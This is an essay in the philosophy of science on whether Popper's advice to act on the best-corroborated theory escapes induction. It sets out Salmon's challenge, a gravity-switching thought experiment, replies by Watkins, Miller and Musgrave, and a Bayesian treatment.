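Popper called it rational to act on the best-tested theory, although he admitted that nobody has good reasons to expect this choice to succeed. He said that the world as we know it might disintegrate in the next second even if our physical theories are true. He thought that most such possibilities do not matter in practice, because nobody can do anything about them. Still, he advised people to bear in mind that something may go wrong with the theory they act on. He did not object to calling the best-tested theory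 the most reliable one available, as long as nobody took this to mean that it is reliable.

### Salmon's challenge

Wesley Salmon presented the best-known objection to this advice at a conference in London in 1965, and he returned to it in *Rational Prediction*. His argument has four steps.

1. A report that a theory has passed its tests concerns the past. Popper insisted on this himself, and it means that the report alone implies nothing about the future.
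2. People who have to act need to predict what will happen if they do one thing or another.
3. They get predictions by combining a general theory with particular observations. Infinitely many unrefuted theories give conflicting predictions when combined with the same observations.
4. To act rationally, people therefore need a reason to prefer one of these theories as a source of predictions.

If a theory's record in past tests is a reason to prefer its predictions, then that record is evidence about the future, and using it is induction. If it is not, a person who acts on the best-tested theory has no better reason for their predictions than someone who acts on any other unrefuted theory. Salmon asked only for some reason to prefer the predictions, not for a guarantee that they would come true.

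Salmon stressed that people make predictions for different purposes. In his example, a physicist on an aeroplane bet a stewardess a miniature bottle of Scotch that a child's helium balloon would move forward during take-off, and won. A theorist testing the hypothesis that all loose objects in an accelerating cabin move backwards would have learned from the failed prediction, whereas the stewardess just lost the bet. Popper may therefore be right about which theory a theorist should prefer without being right about which one to act on.

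Popper replied that theories have predictive import and that statements about corroboration have none, although these statements "motivate and justify our preference" for one theory over another. Salmon answered by distinguishing content from import. "No smoking, please" predicts nothing, but a sign with these words may well affect what happens in the room. Similarly, the rule "use the better-corroborated theory for predictions" does not describe the future but determines which predictions people make. Salmon wanted to know what justifies the rule.

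John Watkins, whose reply to Salmon was endorsed by Popper, had tried in 1968 to justify acting on the better-corroborated theory. He imagined a person who must act on one of two conflicting hypotheses when the costs and benefits favour neither. Watkins said it would be rational to choose the better-corroborated one, since the person "has nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the person could toss a coin, or choose the hypothesis that takes fewer letters to write down. If Watkins meant that the person has no other *rational* basis for choosing, he was assuming that corroboration is a rational basis, which is the point in dispute.

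Popper's remark that no method is more rational than critical discussion has the same weakness. If no method of prediction is justified, we can also say that nothing is more rational than believing the messages in fortune cookies.

### Putnam, Worrall and Norton

In 1974 the philosopher Hilary Putnam complained that Popper had ignored the practical use of science. He argued that science would be "a wholly unimportant activity" if a law's success in severe tests did not even suggest that it would pass further tests, including the test posed by each practical application.

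This goes too far, because people may value an explanation of the planets' motions without using it for anything. But Popper could not defend himself that way, because he also gave advice about action.

In *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*, John Worrall (1989) imagines someone who claims, without evidence, that falling bodies will soon start to accelerate in proportion to the cube of the time they have been falling. We would call this person irrational, and we would call anyone who encouraged passengers to board an aeroplane designed on that assumption criminally irresponsible. Worrall asks what these firm judgements are based on, since all the evidence for the accepted law comes from the past.

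In a later survey chapter, *Philosophy of Science*, Worrall argues that reporting that our best theories are so far unrefuted is not enough to support such judgements. We also need a reason to think that their past record reflects how near they are to the truth overall, or at least how they are likely to perform in future, since it is logically possible for theories that have done badly so far to do better from now on. Lakatos had wanted to fill this same gap with an inductive principle.

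John Norton restates the challenge in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, a chapter in *Karl Popper and the Open Future of the Philosophy of Science* (2026), edited by Yafeng Shan. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments and grades its findings with terms such as "very likely", meaning a probability of 90 to 100 per cent. Norton doubts that the panel could persuade governments to act on its predictions if it could say only that nobody had refuted them yet.

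A follower of Popper could also say, for example, that rival explanations of the warming had failed tests that the accepted one passed. But the panel also assigns probabilities to claims about the future, and a report of corroboration can't provide those.

### A rival that changes next year

Salmon's third step is easier to assess with a particular rival in mind. Engineers rarely need all of Newton's theory. They need the claim that bodies near the Earth move as the theory implies, to within a small error. Nobody has refuted this claim, which I will call the engineer's law.

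The switching theory agrees with the engineer's law about everything before the end of this year but implies that gravity will be twice as strong from then on. It has therefore passed every test the engineer's law has passed. If it is true, a bridge that can bear one and a half times its expected load will collapse in January.

Most of Popper's standards do not distinguish between the two theories. Each makes a definite prediction about next year, so they are equally testable, and there is no logical reason to assign them different content. They entail the same evidence, so if their logical probabilities are equal, they get the same score on the formula for degree of corroboration, C. Scientists might still dismiss the switching theory on three grounds found in Popper's rules of method.

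Popper's objection to ad hoc hypotheses does not apply to the switching theory, although the theory looks ad hoc. He objected to hypotheses that people introduce solely to save a theory from refutation, and the engineer's law has not failed. The switching theory is also easy to refute, since anyone can test it by hanging a bag of sugar on a spring scale in January. Norton holds that a theory's history does not affect the evidence for it, and he extends this view to the charge of being ad hoc. Nineteenth-century physicists repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. On Popper's approach, the hypothesis that the Earth is momentarily at rest in the ether is ad hoc if its proposer knew of these results but not otherwise, although the hypothesis and the evidence are the same either way.

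The switching theory also solves no problem. According to David Miller in *The Objectives of Science*, Popper soon added to his criterion of falsifiability that a scientific hypothesis must be an attempt to solve a genuine problem, so scientists need not accept testable hypotheses that nobody would bother to test. The switching theory explains past motions no better than the engineer's law does, and it raises the new question of why gravity should change on that date.

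This gives physicists a good reason to work on something else, but little reason to think the theory is false, because gravity could change whether or not anyone had an explanation for it. The engineer does have a problem, which is how much the traffic on the bridge will weigh next year, and the switching theory implies an answer.

Finally, nobody has tested either the switching theory or the engineer's law where the two differ, so the lack of tests there doesn't favor the law.

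A defender of the engineer's law may point out that experience has refuted many theories like the switching theory, such as the theories that gravity would double in 1800, in 1900 and in 2000. But the switching theory also implied that gravity would not double in those years. Inferring from these failures that the switching theory will fail too means reasoning from observed cases to an unobserved one.

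The engineer's law mentions no date, but this does not make it simpler, because whether a law mentions a date depends on the words used to state it. Suppose "grav" means the strength of gravity up to the end of this year and half its strength afterwards. Then grav is constant if the switching theory is true, and halves in January if the engineer's law is true. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced words of this kind into the discussion of induction in the 1950s, and Miller's "minnesotan" weather works in a similar way.

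Popper also remarks that we can ignore catastrophes we can do nothing about, but this does not apply here either, because the engineer could build a stronger bridge. His grounds for dismissing such theories therefore explain why nobody investigates them, but give no reason to think them false.

Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence rested on the principle that nature is uniform, on which inductivists rely. Popper wrote in his autobiography that a realist, someone who believes in an external world, necessarily believes in regularities, and Salmon suggested that this was a version of that principle. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a critical rationalist website, answers that Popper did not infer realism from observations but held it as a conjecture, to be kept only as long as it withstands criticism.

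That answer clears Popper of inconsistency, but it does not help the engineer. The conjecture that the world contains regularities does not favour the engineer's law over the switching theory, which also describes a regularity, though one that includes a date.

### Whether rationality requires the choice

Danny Frederick accepts that Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory relies on induction, and drops it. He argues that Popper's theory of science encourages scientists to act *against* the best-tested theory, since testing a theory means trying to bring about something it rules out. His examples are Galileo, who built a telescope although the best optical theory of the day implied that it was impossible, and Edison, who made an electric light that scientists had unanimously considered impossible.

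Frederick concludes that a person can rationally act on the best-tested theory, because it may be true, or against it, because it may be false. He thinks that people who want theories they can rely on, such as Elie Zahar, are asking for something nobody can have. Zahar held that theoretical science doesn't need an inductive principle but that technology needs the notion of reliability.

Frederick's position is consistent but hard to accept. If rationality merely permits acting on the engineer's law, it also permits using Worrall's cube law to build an aeroplane.

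Frederick responds to the standard example by saying that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can try many ways other than jumping out of a tenth-storey window. That is sensible advice, but the only reason to avoid the window is the expectation that the law will hold. Galileo and Edison risked little more than time and money in their experiments. These examples show that it can be rational to bet a small stake against an accepted theory, but they do not show that betting a large one is equally rational.

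### Miller: acting without reasons

Miller thinks Salmon is demanding something nobody needs. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that good reasons are impossible to obtain (as Hume showed), unnecessary for rational thought and action (as Popper showed), and useless even if we had them (as Socrates indicated in Plato's *Meno*). Socrates observes that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will arrive just as surely as one who knows the way. Likewise, a bridge will stand if the engineer's predictions are true, whatever her reasons for making them.

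Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, says that people can rationally adopt a proposal or decline to adopt it in the first place. They are irrational only if they keep one that has failed to withstand serious criticism.

Popper used a version of this idea, which he credited to Miller, when he restated his advice in 1974. He suggested looking at proposed actions instead of theories. Suppose one proposal is for an ordinary bridge and another is for a bridge with half as much steel. Critics use the best-tested theories to work out that the second bridge would collapse, so they reject it. If the ordinary bridge survives their criticism, it is rational to build it, and this doesn't require claiming that a proposal which survives criticism will probably succeed.

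The difficulty is that the outcome depends on which theories the critics use. Critics who used the switching theory would predict that the ordinary bridge will collapse in January and reject it instead. Popper anticipated the question of why critics should use the best-tested theories. He answered that choosing to criticise a proposal by the standards of, for example, modern medicine instead of phrenology is itself a practical decision, and that people should adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism. He admitted that this leads to an infinite regress, but called it "transparently harmless".

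Salmon replied that Popper was only repeating the recommendation in dispute. The regress may be harmless when we compare medicine with phrenology, because phrenology has failed tests. But the switching theory has the same test record as the engineer's law, so no step in the regress gives us a reason to prefer either.

Miller can reply that the engineer is free to conjecture that her law is true. If she does, she must regard the switching theory as false, because it contradicts her law, and she can criticise proposals on that basis. In *The Objectives of Science*, he complains about cartoons in which people who don't trust induction drink poison or try to fly off a roof. He says that someone who accepts a generalisation without support isn't accepting it irrationally, let alone rejecting it.

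This shows that people who reject induction can behave sensibly, but not that they should, because someone who conjectures that the switching theory is true has broken none of Miller's rules. Miller himself says that if a report contradicts theory A but not theory C, we can deduce only that A should not be preferred to C as regards truth. That gives no ranking of two theories that no report contradicts.

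The argument from the *Meno* is also weaker than it looks. A traveller who already has a true opinion needs nothing more, but a traveller with two conflicting maps would like a reason to choose one before setting out. Miller replies that Hume showed there can be no such reason. If so, we cannot have reasons for trusting a prediction, but it does not follow that they would be useless.

Some critics who share much of Popper's outlook think that Miller gives up too much. Alan Musgrave wrote that if Miller's interpretation is correct, critical rationalism, Popper's general philosophy, is "another name for irrationalism". *David Miller and Rationality without “Good Reasons”?* argues that Miller's rejection of good reasons is too radical, and unacceptable on both Popper's view and Musgrave's. Miller discussed decision making in his 2014 paper on the hard questions facing critical rationalists.

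### Watkins: the attainable aim of science

In *Science and Scepticism* (1984), Watkins tried to explain why the best-corroborated theory is the right one to accept. He argued that an aim is reasonable only if people can pursue it, and that certain truth is out of reach. Scientists can pursue deeper and more unified explanations that yield more exact predictions, and they can require these explanations to be possibly true, meaning that scientists have tried their best to find fault with them and failed. Watkins argued that the best-corroborated theory best meets this aim, so theorists have a reason to accept it but no reason to think it true.

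This is a better answer for theorists than Popper's, because it states what the preference is for. It may also exclude the switching theory, since a law that changes on an arbitrary date is less unified than a constant one. But an engineer wants a bridge that stands, and a unified explanation helps her only if unified theories are more likely to predict correctly. Watkins recognised that theorists and people who have to act face different problems, and gave a separate argument about action.

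Watkins compared rules for choosing theories. One rule is to act on the best-corroborated theory. A contrary rule, which he called counter-corroboration, is to act on theories that have done worse in tests. He argued that people can use evidence, without induction, to prefer the hypothesis that, over the whole of human history, the first rule is more successful.

*Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) replies that success over all of human history is irrelevant, because nobody has to act in the past. Watkins had to presuppose induction to reject the claim that counter-corroboration will be more successful in the *future*.

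The objection is sound, and the problem of the switching theory also arises for rules. Consider the rule of acting on the best-corroborated theory until the end of this year and on the worst-corroborated one after that. So far it has recommended the same actions as Watkins's rule and has been equally successful, so the record alone can't justify preferring Watkins's rule for next year.

Watkins defended a modified version of his argument in 1988 and replied to Worrall's criticism. He was more modest in *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction* (1995), where he recalls telling John Searle at a congress in 1983 that he had to hurry because he was due to solve the problem of induction at 2.15. Searle replied that he had to go too, as he was due to solve the mind-body problem.

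### Musgrave: reasonable belief without justified content

Musgrave distinguishes believing something, which is a state a person is in, from the content of the belief, which is a statement. He accepts Hume's argument that past observations give no reason for the statement that copper bars will expand tomorrow, but denies that this makes it unreasonable to *believe* that they will. He holds that if a theory has best withstood serious criticism, this is a good reason for believing it, but not a reason for the theory itself.

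On this view, Salmon's argument overlooks that the record of past tests makes it reasonable to believe the predictions of the best-tested theory, and so to act on them, even though the record does not imply anything about the future or make any prediction probable. This fits the way we judge people, since we can think a doctor was reasonable to believe a diagnosis that turned out to be false.

Miller objects that Musgrave's principle is circular. Musgrave says it is reasonable to adopt the principle because it has itself best withstood criticism. He admits the circularity and replies that any general theory of reasonable belief faces the same objection. He is right, since an inductivist who defends induction by its past success also argues in a circle. But then a principle's ability to support itself is no sign that it is a good one. The principle that it is reasonable to believe whatever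 one's horoscope recommends also supports itself if the horoscope recommends the principle.

Mayo objects that critical rationalists say it is reasonable to believe what has best survived criticism, yet deny that their method is reliable. If surviving criticism does not make a theory's predictions more likely to come true, it is hard to see why surviving it would make them reasonable to believe. The doctor's belief seems reasonable because we assume that careful diagnoses are usually right.

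Mayo's requirement that tests be severe answers the objection in ordinary cases, but it does not rule out the switching theory, because no test run this year could expose an error that appears only next year.

Musgrave could say that people have criticised the switching theory as arbitrary, so it has not survived criticism as well as the engineer's law has. This gives the ranking he wants. But then his claim that it is reasonable to act on the engineer's law no longer implies that a bridge built on it is more likely to stand than one built on the switching theory, and a person about to cross would want to know whether it is.

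### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian engineer gives each theory a probability and chooses the design with the lowest expected cost. Suppose she considers only the engineer's law and the switching theory, a bridge strong enough for doubled gravity costs an extra 20 million dollars, and a collapse would cost 2 billion. The stronger bridge is worth building if the probability of the switching theory is above 20 million divided by 2 billion, or 1 per cent.

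| Probability of the switching theory | Expected cost of a collapse | Cheaper choice overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $2,000 | Ordinary bridge |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | Ordinary bridge |
| 1 in 20 | $100 million | Stronger bridge |

This approach answers Salmon's challenge directly, because the probabilities concern the future. It also takes account of what is at stake, which Popper's advice does not. Popper told people to allow for the possibility that a theory will fail them, but they cannot work out from its degree of corroboration how large a safety margin they need. With probabilities, it can be reasonable to rely on a theory when building a garden shed but not when building a nuclear reactor.

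However, the probabilities in the table do not come from the evidence. Both theories entail every result so far, so those results have never changed the ratio between the theories' probabilities. An engineer who started with a probability of 1 in 20 for the switching theory still has that probability after centuries of successful tests, and will keep it until January.

Bayesians argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability because, as Worrall explains in his survey, a person whose degrees of belief break these rules can be offered a set of bets that they consider fair but that will lose them money whatever happens. Anyone who gives the two theories probabilities that add up to 1 avoids this trap, so the argument does not favour any row of the table.

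To a follower of Popper, the Bayesian who gives the switching theory a low probability before looking at any evidence is assuming that gravity will probably go on as before, which Hume said nobody could justify. Frederick adds that people may find a theory subjectively probable but have no grounds for connecting that feeling with truth or objective probability.

Norton thinks particular facts can fill the gap without any general principle. He says each good inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject. For example, Darwin's inference from the breeding of pigeons to natural selection depends on animals having heritable traits. In the present case, the relevant facts would presumably be what physicists know about gravity. Norton holds that in a mature science, other facts inductively support these facts, in a large network that needs no foundation.

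Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, replies that even local inferences involve general principles, and that having to justify them threatens to bring back the usual problem. For example, every observation physicists have made of gravity dates from before January, and so agrees with both the switching theory and its rival.

Some Bayesians accept the charge. In *Hume's Problem*, Colin Howson treats Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic, in which a conclusion is only as good as the initial probabilities. He agrees with Hume that nothing justifies those probabilities absolutely. An engineer who wants to build the ordinary bridge must therefore start with a probability below 1 per cent for the switching theory, and no test before January can give her a reason to start that low.
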